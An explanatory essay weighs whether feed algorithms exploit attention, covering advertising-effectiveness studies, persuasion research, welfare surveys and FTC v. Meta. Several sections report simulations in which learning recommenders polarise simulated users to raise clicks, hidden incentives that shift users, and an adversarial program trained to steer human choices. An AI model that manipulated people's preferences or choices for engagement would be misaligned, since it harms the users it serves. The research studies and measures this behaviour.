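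This can happen on a real service only if the system gains from results well beyond the next click, its recommendations can change what people want, the changed people are worth more to it, and the gain is large enough to show up in noisy data. The forum post grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that present ones do, because showing people what they already like probably earns far more than slowly changing what they like. It also distinguishes a change in preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a good channel and watches the rest of its videos may have wanted such videos all along.

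### What the simulations found

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups tested parts of the argument on simulated users, because they could not observe real users' preferences directly and trying to manipulate real people would have raised ethical problems. Each group assumed in its simulation that recommendations change people, so the results show what a learning system does when it can change its users but are not evidence that real feeds have changed anyone.

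*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) provides the clearest demonstration. Its recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans made articles from the other side raise a user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%, because studies had found that exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions.

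With a left-wing user, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user was now keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not usefully polarise. The system also used this strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

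A much simpler rule earned similar totals by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to the source with the most clicks. A company would therefore have lost little by avoiding the manipulation, at least in this simulation. But the learning method settled on the manipulative strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, even though the advantage was small and perhaps too small to matter.

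In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that avoiding all this by building only myopic systems is harder than it sounds. Like Harris, they pointed out that a system can become more accurate when its users become easier to predict, either because they change or because the less predictable ones leave. Such an incentive is "hidden" if the learning method doesn't respond to it, and changing the method can reveal it.

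They tested this with a game in which cooperating costs a player half a point now and brings one point in the next round. A myopic learner, which cares only about the present round, should never cooperate, and ordinary learners built to be myopic behaved as expected. The researchers then added an outer layer that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. These learners often cooperated, although each was still built to be myopic, because the outer layer had selected those that happened to be benefiting from earlier cooperation. With one standard method, learners cooperated 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five even without the outer layer.

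In a simulated news service, the same outer layer sped up both gains in accuracy and shifts in users' interests and the mix of users. The extra shift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may pass a safety check that stronger ones would fail. A remedy that moved learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple games but not in the news service.

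A/B testing resembles that outer layer, so repeated tests could select a ranking model that changes users in profitable ways. However, Krueger and colleagues did not simulate A/B tests, and a week-long test can select only for changes that appear within that week.

### Measuring and penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and a colleague asked whether a company could detect such effects before releasing a system. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how people's tastes would develop under a new recommender. It compares the result with the tastes people started with and the tastes they would have developed under a random feed.

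The test used simulated users whose choices became less erratic in certain regions of taste, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those regions. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated histories. The first column of figures scores the items users chose by their tastes at the time. The other two columns score the same items by users' tastes at the start and by the tastes they would have had with a random feed.

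| System | Scored by current tastes | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system had the highest engagement, but what people ended up choosing scored slightly below zero when judged by their original tastes. Adding the other two scores to the system's objective largely removed the effect. It reduced engagement by 30% compared with the original planning system, but by only about 8% compared with the myopic system. The method also ranked the planning systems correctly when it had to rely on its own estimates of users' tastes, as a company would.

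Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and they warned that real users have more complicated tastes. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this kind of manipulation occurs in practice.

### Drift without planning

Engineers have been slower to adopt reinforcement learning than these researchers feared. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and others had begun to use it in their systems, and the forum post cites a Facebook paper on using it to decide when to send notifications. But in 2026 De Pasquale and colleagues described such methods as "largely experimental" and not yet widely used in production. The ranking model that X published predicts responses to single posts, as do most of the systems described so far. This is a serious objection to Russell's claim about existing feeds, because his argument depends on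 software that benefits from a user's future behaviour.

It is a weaker objection to the broader worry, because a myopic system can change people too. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this by treating the recommender and its users as a control system, like a thermostat and a room, in which each responds to the other. A number *x* between 0 and 1 stands for a user's interest in a topic or agreement with it, and *r* is the stance of the item the system recommends. After each item,

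new x = (1 − α)x + αr,

where α is the strength of the influence. The system shows items with *r* = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and items with *r* = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, a person who starts at 0.6 reaches 0.86 after ten items and 0.98 after thirty. A person who starts at 0.4 falls to 0.02. The system plans nothing and only matches each item to the user's present view, but two people who began close together finish at opposite ends.

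The mix of users can also drift. In a second example, a service starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. The system finds something to recommend to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, and those who get nothing leave. Newcomers resemble the users already there, so the second group comes to dominate the service.

Treating the problem as one of control also suggests making the users' long-run state part of the objective. In simulations with 100 users, De Pasquale and colleagues mixed in random items and found less polarisation but also less engagement. They expect a better trade-off from a system that chooses items that present an unfamiliar viewpoint but otherwise suit the user. However, the simulated drift follows from the assumed formula, and they acknowledge that real people also engage with things that enrage them. A company using such a controller would also be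 steering opinion deliberately, and would have to decide where opinion should go.

### Which changes are illegitimate?

Every recommender influences taste, and people often welcome the result. A listener whose music app introduces them to jazz may be glad of it for life. A standard that penalised every change from a person's starting tastes would count this as harm, and Carroll and colleagues call that standard "very crude". Their alternative baseline, the tastes a person would develop with a random feed, allows for some change. But a random feed influences people too, and hardly anyone would choose one to guide their taste in music. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to compare against a user who could see all the content and choose freely, but no such user exists, so there is no data.

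Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering by the cause of a recommendation, without judging the tastes that result. A system exploits user tampering, by their definition, if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations had no effect on what people want. This covers the recommender that showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. It would also cover a music app that had learned to play easy jazz first because listeners then come to enjoy the harder kind, which is roughly what a good teacher does. Outsiders would struggle to apply the test to a real service, since they would need to know what the same system would have learned from people whose tastes never change.

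Asking users whether they approve of a change in their tastes doesn't settle whether the change was acceptable, because they answer with their new tastes. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem arises wherever a system learns from human feedback, which now includes language models trained on users' approval. They would rather remove a system's incentive to change people than give it an incentive to keep them as they are, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to a good argument.

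## The view that the power of these systems is overstated

Harris told senators that algorithms had taken control of two billion people's thoughts, and Russell warned that they change what people want. Sceptics doubt both claims. Some dislike the large technology companies as much as Harris does, but think he credits them with abilities that exist mainly in their sales pitches. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from advertising, where a client pays to change people's behaviour and can run an experiment to find out whether it worked.

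### Monopoly or mind control

The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow wrote *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) as a reply to Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard professor who had argued that companies use behavioural data to shape what people do. In a summary that Boing Boing (2020) published, Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm about the companies' influence but doesn't believe they built "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners". He thinks their influence comes from monopoly, which doesn't require a model of anyone's mind. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people believe it because it is dominant. Four or five companies can easily agree on what they want from government, and they have the money to get it. Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy.

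Doctorow also argued on his blog Pluralistic in 2022 that surveillance helps spread conspiracy theories by "finding people, not convincing people". Surveillance data can help a company selling cheerleading uniforms reach cheerleaders, or someone selling fake vaccine cards reach people who already distrust vaccines. If an extremist group grows after it joins Facebook, it may have converted people or merely found those who already agreed with it, and membership figures don't show which.

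Monopoly is worse at explaining how long people stay. Harris blames competition for the lost hours, whereas Doctorow blames the lack of it. Lock-in explains why someone keeps an account on the service their friends use, but not why a visit lasts an hour instead of 40 minutes. TikTok drew a great deal of people's time away from established services even though most new users had few friends there. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) replied that surveillance and monopoly were both to blame. That seems right, since they explain different parts of the companies' power.

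### Critics who repeat the boasts

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that, in the words of *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), "both needs and feeds the hype". One of the paper's examples is US senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. The paper argues that such warnings support the manufacturers' claim that the software works, and distract from the harm it does when it fails.

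Doctorow finds it strange that critics who think Google and Facebook lie about almost everything else in their advertising business believe the companies' claim that their advertisements are irresistible. When Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" in a 2022 speech for radicalising people, Doctorow suggested that Google could put the accusation in its sales literature.

The charge fits some of Harris's testimony, which relied on a YouTube executive's figure for how much traffic recommendations drive. It doesn't fit the A/B tests that engineers publish, since a company that wanted to look all-powerful would be unlikely to advertise a 0.10% gain in time spent. Salespeople exaggerate the merits of products that work as well as products that don't, so Vinsel's point is a good reason to distrust the boasts, but finding out how much of them is true requires measurement.

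### What advertisers get for their money

Tim Hwang, who once led Google's public policy work on artificial intelligence, made the commercial case for this view in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), which is about programmatic advertising, where software buys and places advertisements automatically. Interviewed by Wood (2020) for *What happens if online advertising is just a big, fat bubble?*, Hwang accepted that advertising sometimes works but doubted that the data-driven kind was much better than billboards and magazines. He compared the market to the subprime mortgage market before 2008, because buyers had stopped asking what they were buying. TVREV's *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst*, a 2026 review, repeats one of his examples, in which the bank JPMorgan Chase cut the number of websites carrying its advertisements from 400,000 to 5,000 and saw no change in results.

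A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell found Hwang persuasive on the cost, inaccuracy and fraud of targeted advertising, but worried that he was "shouting into the void". The bubble he describes has not burst, and TVREV puts programmatic spending at over $380 billion, or 89.3% of all spending on display advertising. Steady growth is weak evidence against him, because he argues that buyers can't tell whether the ads work.

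The best-known experiments on whether search advertisements increase sales took place at eBay. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first had the company stop paying two search engines for advertisements on searches that included the word "eBay". The free results just below recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks. They then stopped the company's other Google search advertisements in about 30% of US media markets, chosen at random, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. A simple comparison of spending and sales had suggested a return above 4,100%, or above 1,600% after adjusting for place and date. The return measured in the experiment was −63%, a loss of about 63 cents on every dollar spent. The advertisements did win purchases from new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have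 bought anyway.

Advertising systems are good at predicting who will buy, and better prediction can make an advertisement look more persuasive even when it has persuaded almost nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system shows an advertisement to the 1,000 people most likely to buy a tent, and 50 of them buy one, compared with 10 of 1,000 other people who were not shown it. The advertisement appears to have multiplied sales by five. But if 48 of the 50 buyers would have bought a tent anyway, it produced only two sales.

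Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) measured the size of this error in *Close Enough?*, using 663 randomised experiments at Facebook. They asked whether statistical methods given more than 5,000 facts about each user could recover the true effects without randomisation. The table shows the median increase that the advertisements caused, according to the experiments and to the better of two statistical methods.

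| Outcome | Experiments | Statistical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% |

The advertisements worked, but much less well than the company's rich data suggested. A 5% increase means that if 1,000 people would have bought the product anyway, 1,050 now do.

Such small effects can still pay. At $5 per thousand showings, an advertisement costs half a cent to show, so an advertiser who makes $20 profit per sale breaks even with one extra sale per 4,000 showings. Effects of this size are very hard to detect. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large experiments and found that the typical margin of uncertainty about the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. Hwang is right that many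 advertisers don't know what they are getting, but the same uncertainty means that few can show they are getting nothing. The eBay result also comes from a company that was already well known. Honigberg, in *The Fragility of Digital Advertising and the Future of the Attention Economy*, reports the data scientist Sinan Aral's view that targeted campaigns work best when they tell people about products they didn't know of, which matches eBay's success with new customers.

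### Political persuasion

Political campaigns find it at least as hard to change people's behaviour. Doctorow's favourite example is an experiment during the US congressional elections of 2010, when Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the reminder brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends. Doctorow counts only the 280,000, and puts the effect at 0.39% of the people involved. Including both groups brings it nearer to 0.56%, which is still small. Such margins can decide American elections, though Doctorow says they don't. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. A company that sent reminders only to one side's supporters in a close state could change the result without changing anyone's opinion.

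Changing opinions is harder. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on 34,000 people and found that the average one moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In 2020 a campaign against Donald Trump spent $8.9 million on eight months of social media advertising aimed at persuadable voters in five states. In an experiment covering two million people, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) compared those voters with a randomly chosen control group and found no average effect on turnout. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and may have fallen slightly among those leaning towards Trump.

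These campaigns might have done better with a different message for each voter, a practice called microtargeting. Tappin and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to choose which advertisement to show each person and found this about 70% more persuasive than the alternatives in one of their two studies. Most of the advantage came from one of the two policies in that study, and using more than one fact about each person added nothing. This counts against the idea that campaigns gain power over people by collecting a lot of data about them. In experiments, however, chatbots that can argue back have changed opinions much more than advertisements have.

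### Why people are hard to persuade

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an explanation for these results in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). He argues that people who believed whatever they heard would have been misled too often, so humans evolved ways of checking what others tell them. People compare a message with what they already believe and reject it if the two clash, unless they trust the source or find the arguments good. He concludes that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he extends this to attempts at persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers.

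Nazi propaganda is an obvious test. Doctorow, in an earlier column, wrote that Goebbels created angry mobs without commercial surveillance. But Selb and Munzert (2018) compared voting in places where Hitler had and hadn't spoken before five national elections, and found that his speeches made a negligible difference in all but one election. Their study doesn't measure the effect of controlling every newspaper and radio station, as the Nazis later did. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are less gullible than is often thought, but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

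Vigilance also has a limit, because it works on claims and most of what keeps people in a feed isn't meant to convince them of anything. Someone can doubt every word of a celebrity rumour and still watch the video to the end.

### Earlier panics over new media

Sceptics also point to earlier fears about new technology. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* recalls that Socrates thought writing would make learners forgetful, and that a scholar in 1565 complained that the printing press bombarded people with information. Harris has said that nobody was similarly alarmed about the bicycle, but Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* points out that there was a considerable panic about bicycles.

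In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben explained why panics about new technology recur. She begins with a 1941 study that judged more than half of the children it examined to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Researchers still dispute whether heavy phone use should be called addiction. In her account, people first worry about a new technology, then politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and a newer technology arrives before they reach a conclusion. Orben warns psychologists that their field may be an "accomplice" to the cycle, a warning quoted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*.

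Her account explains well why alarm is poor evidence of harm, since people would be alarmed either way. It also gives a reason to start from a low estimate of the probability of harm, though direct evidence can outweigh the history of past alarms. Suppose one in ten alarms about new media proved justified. If researchers then found evidence six times as likely to appear when a medium is harmful as when it isn't, the probability of harm would rise from 10% to 40%.

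Even the low starting point is less certain than it seems. People call an alarm a panic only after deciding it was mistaken, so a list of panics leaves out the warnings that were right. Worry can also fade for reasons unrelated to safety. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that personal experience of a technology makes people less likely to think it corrupts the young, which could happen whether or not the technology is harmful. Television did not ruin a generation, but those who feared it would take over people's evenings were largely correct. In 2019 Americans watched it for an average of about 2.8 hours a day, according to the government's time-use survey.

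The most important difference is that earlier media were the same for everyone. A radio serial's writers could study ratings and letters, but every child who tuned in heard the same episode. A feed can change what it shows one child because of what that child did a minute ago. The asymmetry argument depends on this ability, and the history of books, radio and bicycles doesn't test it. Being new would not by itself make the ability decisive, since every earlier medium was new in some way and its critics always thought the novelty decisive.

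### Holding attention and changing minds

Defenders of the asymmetry argument have a good reply to most of this evidence. Keeping someone watching for ten more minutes is a different task from changing their vote or selling them a tent, and there are reasons to expect it to be easier. A purchase costs money and usually takes a decision. Staying requires no payment at the time, and where videos play automatically, the viewer keeps watching unless they decide to stop. The viewer has also chosen to open the app to find something to watch, whereas an advertisement interrupts them.

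Holding attention is also easier to learn. In half an hour of thirty-second videos, a feed records 60 responses. If the same person sees 15 advertisements in that half hour and buys something after one in every thousand, an advertiser sees one purchase in about 67 sessions, and the person might have bought the product anyway. A system that learns from experience will improve much faster at the task with more frequent and clearer results.

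The Facebook experiments also suggest that getting people to look is easier than getting them to act. Advertisements raised early steps such as page views by 29% but purchases by only 5%, although the comparison is imperfect because different campaigns tracked different outcomes. Weak persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a system is weak at capturing attention. The sceptics have seriously weakened the claim that algorithms control what people think, but they have barely weakened the claim that algorithms can take some of a person's time against their wishes.

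A sceptic can reply that the measured effects on time spent are small too. The companies' A/B tests are as rigorous as eBay's experiment, and they typically show gains of less than 1%. But each of those tests compares a highly developed feed with a slightly better one, so it shows little about the total effect of the feed's learning. The eBay experiment switched the advertisements off, and the equivalent for a feed would be to switch off the learning.

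The weakness of advertising may even push companies to take up more of people's time. If one showing in 4,000 produces a sale, a company funded by advertising has to show a great many ads, which it can do only if people spend many hours on the service. Doctorow and Hwang may therefore be right that the companies are poor at changing minds, and Harris may also be right about why they want viewers to stay.

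## The view that people are getting what they choose

Many defenders of these services accept that a good feed holds attention very well, and say people stay longer because the software has got better at finding things they enjoy. Someone who spends an hour on a feed could have read a book or gone to bed, and economists usually treat such a choice as evidence of what the person wants. They call this revealed preference, and many trust it more than stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked, because people don't have to give anything up to say they want something.

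### Why a better match could raise both time and welfare

Suppose the first minute of a feed is worth 4 cents to a viewer, each minute after that is worth 0.1 cents less than the one before, and the viewer's next-best use of a minute is worth 1 cent. A viewer who stops at the right moment leaves after 30 minutes. If better recommendations make every minute worth a cent more, the same viewer leaves after 40 minutes and gains more from the visit. Autoplay could also stretch the visit to 40 minutes by making it harder to stop, but the last ten minutes would then be worth less than the alternative.

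| | Minutes watched | Net benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 30 | 45 cents |
| Better-matched feed | 40 | 80 cents |
| Original feed with autoplay | 40 | 40 cents |

The company's records would show the same 33% rise in time spent in both cases. The revealed-preference defence assumes that most real increases resemble the second row, while Harris and Williams assume that many resemble the third. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a measure of value that doesn't depend on time spent.

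### What people would need to be paid to leave

Economists measure the benefit of a product as consumer surplus, the most a person would pay for it minus what they do pay. A buyer who would pay $100 for shoes and gets them for $70 gains $30. Facebook charges its users nothing, so its value to them can't be estimated from prices. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered US users money to give it up for a month. Each person saw a single sum between $1 and $1,000 and said whether they would take it. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers acted on the answers of one respondent in every 200. If that respondent had agreed to leave, they were paid after the researchers checked that they had stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, but the margins of error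 were too wide to show that the value had fallen.

In a larger survey without real payments, the median American internet user wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for all social media. People spend far longer on social media than on maps, so time spent is a poor guide to value across different kinds of service. The amounts are rough, since twelve months of Facebook at the 2017 price would come to $453, more than the survey's figure for all social media. One likely reason is that the survey included people who rarely use social media.

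*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent estimates, from late 2023. It surveyed 9,395 Americans about offers of money to give up a service for a month, and made the offers real for one in a hundred. On average, users wanted $101 to give up Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. A few people with very high demands can pull up these averages, so they don't show that Facebook's value has more than doubled since 2017. Over a year, each service produced between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus in the United States. Aral and colleagues warn in their supplement that such yearly totals may be too high, because people may give extra weight to immediate rewards, have formed a habit, or find it hard to switch to something else.

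In both studies, people who spent more time on a service also valued it more. This fits the view that time reflects enjoyment, but the same pattern would appear with a habit, since heavy smokers would presumably want more money than light smokers would to give up cigarettes for a month.

The offers also compare the whole service with nothing. In the table above, the viewer with autoplay stays ten minutes too long but still gains 40 cents from the visit, and so would want at least that much to miss it. The valuations are therefore good evidence that people get something they care about from these services, but very weak evidence that they spend the right amount of time on them.

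### Paying people to stop

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, measured what happened to people who left Facebook. They recruited 2,743 users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100, or roughly $3.60 for each hour given up, since deactivation freed about an hour a day. The researchers then randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

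Those who left watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. They became less politically polarised but knew less about the news, and they reported slightly higher well-being. When the researchers asked again how much they would need to be paid to stay away, those who had left named lower sums than the control group did. Allcott and colleagues concluded that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus.

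People demanded $100 to give up Facebook and then felt a little better without it, which is awkward for the revealed-preference view. Habit could explain this, because part of the payment would compensate people for breaking the habit, and they would no longer need that compensation once the habit was gone. Fear of missing out could also raise the price. A student may want $100 mainly because classmates will keep arranging parties on Facebook, a problem the student might not face if everyone left together.

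A defender can reply that people care about more than their mood. The participants who left Facebook knew less about the news, and someone might reasonably give up a little happiness to follow an election. The experiment also left out the people who asked for $102 or more, who may have had the most to lose. And participants' valuations of Facebook fell only modestly after a month without it.

### A sentence both sides can cite

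In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia adopted much of this defence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The commission, which enforces US competition law, had accused Meta of holding an illegal monopoly through Facebook and Instagram. It argued, among other things, that users kept asking for more posts from friends and that Meta could safely ignore them. Boasberg thought this made no sense. He wrote that Meta wants people to spend "as much time on its apps as possible" and sets its algorithms to show them "the content they most want to see".

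Defenders can cite the sentence because it describes a company that gets people's time by pleasing them, while critics can cite it as a court's finding that Meta is trying to maximise that time. Pleasing people and maximising their time are easily compatible if time spent measures what people want, and Boasberg relied heavily on that measure. He acknowledged that users said in surveys that they wanted more from their friends, but thought their actions told "a different story".

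Boasberg was referring to two experiments. Facebook had shown some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, and the time they spent hardly changed. Instagram had withheld Reels, its short videos recommended from strangers' accounts, from a control group. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Boasberg added that Reels carried fewer advertisements than the rest of the app, so Meta was giving up short-term revenue to provide it.

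The first experiment shows that friends' posts didn't affect how much time users spent, not that users were indifferent to them. A company that judged its feed by time would therefore have had no reason to act on what users said. The Reels results are better evidence for the defence, because people who got nothing from the videos would have had little reason to open the app more often. But if openings rose by about 10% and total time by 48%, the average visit became about a third longer, and longer visits account for most of the extra time. People may have stayed longer because the videos were better or because they were harder to leave, which is again the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

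Boasberg had good reason to distrust some of the surveys. Meta's regular polls asked whether people thought the company cared about its users, and scores rose when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that he would give away much of his wealth. If people were asked whether they were glad they had watched what they did last night, their answers would depend much less on the news.

In *To beat the algorithm, you need to start paying attention*, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called Boasberg's statement generous. In his view, Meta shows him what it wants him to see, and if it wanted to know his preferences, "it could ask me". He wrote that competition with TikTok had made Meta's apps better at serving the company and worse for their users.

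The ruling doesn't settle that disagreement. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the FTC lost because it failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, which is a separate question. According to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), the agency was asking an appeals court in October to reinstate the case.

### When a feed shows less than the best match

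Boasberg argued that Meta had no reason to hold back content that would bring people in. Economic theory suggests one. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a feed that earns money from advertisements and gets its videos from independent creators. Each viewer likes one category, such as sport or cookery. A unit of attention costs the viewer *c*, whatever is on the screen, so the viewer's net gain is

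vq − c for a video in the favourite category, and −c for any other video or an advertisement,

where *q* is the video's quality and *v* is how much this viewer cares about quality. Creators want large audiences and work harder to get them. A company that knows all this and wants to maximise advertising revenue should recommend a video to a viewer whenever

viewer's net gain + value to the creator's fans of the extra effort > 0.

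A company can gain by showing people videos they don't want, even when it knows their taste perfectly. For example, showing a cookery video to 100 sports fans might cost them 1 cent each, or $1 in total. If the larger audience leads the cook to make a video worth an extra 0.2 cents to each of 1,000 cookery fans, those fans gain $2. The company gains too, because it can show the cookery fans more advertisements before they leave.

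If the company also knows exactly how much each viewer values quality, it does best by adding advertisements until every viewer is only just willing to stay. Everyone in the model has self-control and chooses freely, but the viewers end up no better off than if they had stayed away. When the company can't observe how much viewers value quality, it has to leave some of them better off.

Real services seem far from the extreme case. According to the US District Court, Meta adjusts the number of advertisements to each user's tolerance, but removing them for a group of Facebook users increased the time they spent on the site by only 7%. Fewer than 0.01% of users have taken up the ad-free versions that Meta offers in Europe from €5.99 a month. If the valuations are even roughly right, people still benefit a good deal after putting up with the advertisements.

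In the model, a company that can pay creators in cash becomes more willing to do so as advertising revenue rises, and then has less need to reward them with unsuitable viewers. A law that made advertising less profitable could therefore make recommendations less accurate. Chen and colleagues offer this as a prediction to test.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models advertising in chatbots and finds that it can benefit users broadly if it harms the quality of answers only mildly. If the harm is severe, the users who value quality most can end up worse off. A cap on advertising can help users, but unless the harm is extreme, tightening the cap slightly costs the company at least as much as users gain.

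### The objection from paternalism

Even if a feed leaves some people worse off, a liberal can ask what right anyone else has to interfere. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. On this view, someone who wants to spend every evening watching pressure-washing videos may do so without having to justify it. Klein sums up the companies' version of this defence as "Who are you to judge what they want?" and admits that the question is hard to answer.

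Liberals also suspect that critics call attention exploited when they dislike what holds it. People say that someone who reads a novel until three in the morning is absorbed and that someone who watches short videos until three is hooked, even though both may be equally tired the next day. Klein quotes the technology critic Max Read, who compares the campaign against social media to the temperance movement and traces it to "middle-class concerns for general social welfare". Klein sees some truth in this but replies that society can't avoid taking a view of what it means to live well.

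That reply leaves him open to the liberal objection, because people disagree deeply about what living well involves. Williams is less open to it because he judges technology by the goals of the person using it. The test for both the novel reader and the video watcher is then whether they wanted to stay up. If both regularly wish they had stopped, both have a self-control problem, whatever the book's literary merit.

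The objection is stronger against remedies that take away something adults like, such as a ban on a feed, than against those that leave them the choice, such as a setting that turns off autoplay. It is also weaker against Klein's first proposal, which is to protect children, because Mill excluded children from his principle.

### Choices on a designed screen

People's choices also depend on how someone else has arranged the options. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 on a US company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up. Both groups were free to decide, so neither figure shows how many employees wanted a pension plan. Similarly, a person who lets the next video play has made a kind of choice, but may not have thought about it. Instagram's users preferred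 having Reels to not having it, but the experiment didn't offer them a version that selected videos for something other than time spent watching.

Taken too far, this reply would discredit every choice, since librarians and shopkeepers also arrange the options. A choice is better evidence of what someone wants if they have tried the alternative and can easily return to it. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook for four weeks nearly met that standard. Most of them went back afterwards, which suggests that they wanted the service. But several weeks later they were using its mobile app about 22% less than the control group.

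## How far learning systems can steer attention and choice

If a system can push people's choices wherever its makers like, those choices are poor evidence of what people want. The first factual question between Harris and his critics is therefore how strongly these systems can influence people. Researchers have studied this in laboratories, by building software to steer people's choices in simple games, and on working services, by removing the ranking to see what changes.

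### Training a machine against people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the clearest laboratory demonstration. In one of its games, a player chooses between two squares 100 times, seeing a happy or sad face after each choice and earning a cent for each happy one. Before each choice, a computer decides which squares would pay out. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so neither square is better. Its objective is to get the player to choose one of them, the target, as often as possible.

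A program would need far too many games to learn this by practising on people, so Dezfouli and colleagues had it practise on a stand-in.

1. They fitted a small neural network to the records of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. After each choice, the network updates a short list of numbers summarising the player's history and uses it to estimate the probability of each next choice. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people really made.
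2. They froze this model and trained a second program, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary reads the model's summary of the player, assigns the next rewards, and scores a point whenever the model picks the target.
3. They had 157 new people play against the adversary. The model now made no choices of its own. It tracked each person's choices and kept the adversary informed.

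People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two equally good squares. The adversary got around the rule about equal rewards by rewarding the target until the player settled on it, then assigning rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. If a player strayed, it briefly assigned more rewards to the target. Some players tended to try the other square once and go back, so it assigned a reward to that square just after they left.

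Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two more games. In one, people press a key when they see a common shape but not when they see a rare one, and the adversary decides when the rare shapes appear. In the other, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can invest some with a partner. The investment triples, and the adversary, playing the partner, decides how much to return.

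| Game | People the model learned from | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time, against 50% by chance |
| Common and rare shapes | 770 | 139 | 11.7 mistakes on average, against 9.5 with shapes in random order |
| Investment, adversary seeking profit | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
| Investment, adversary seeking equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random partner |

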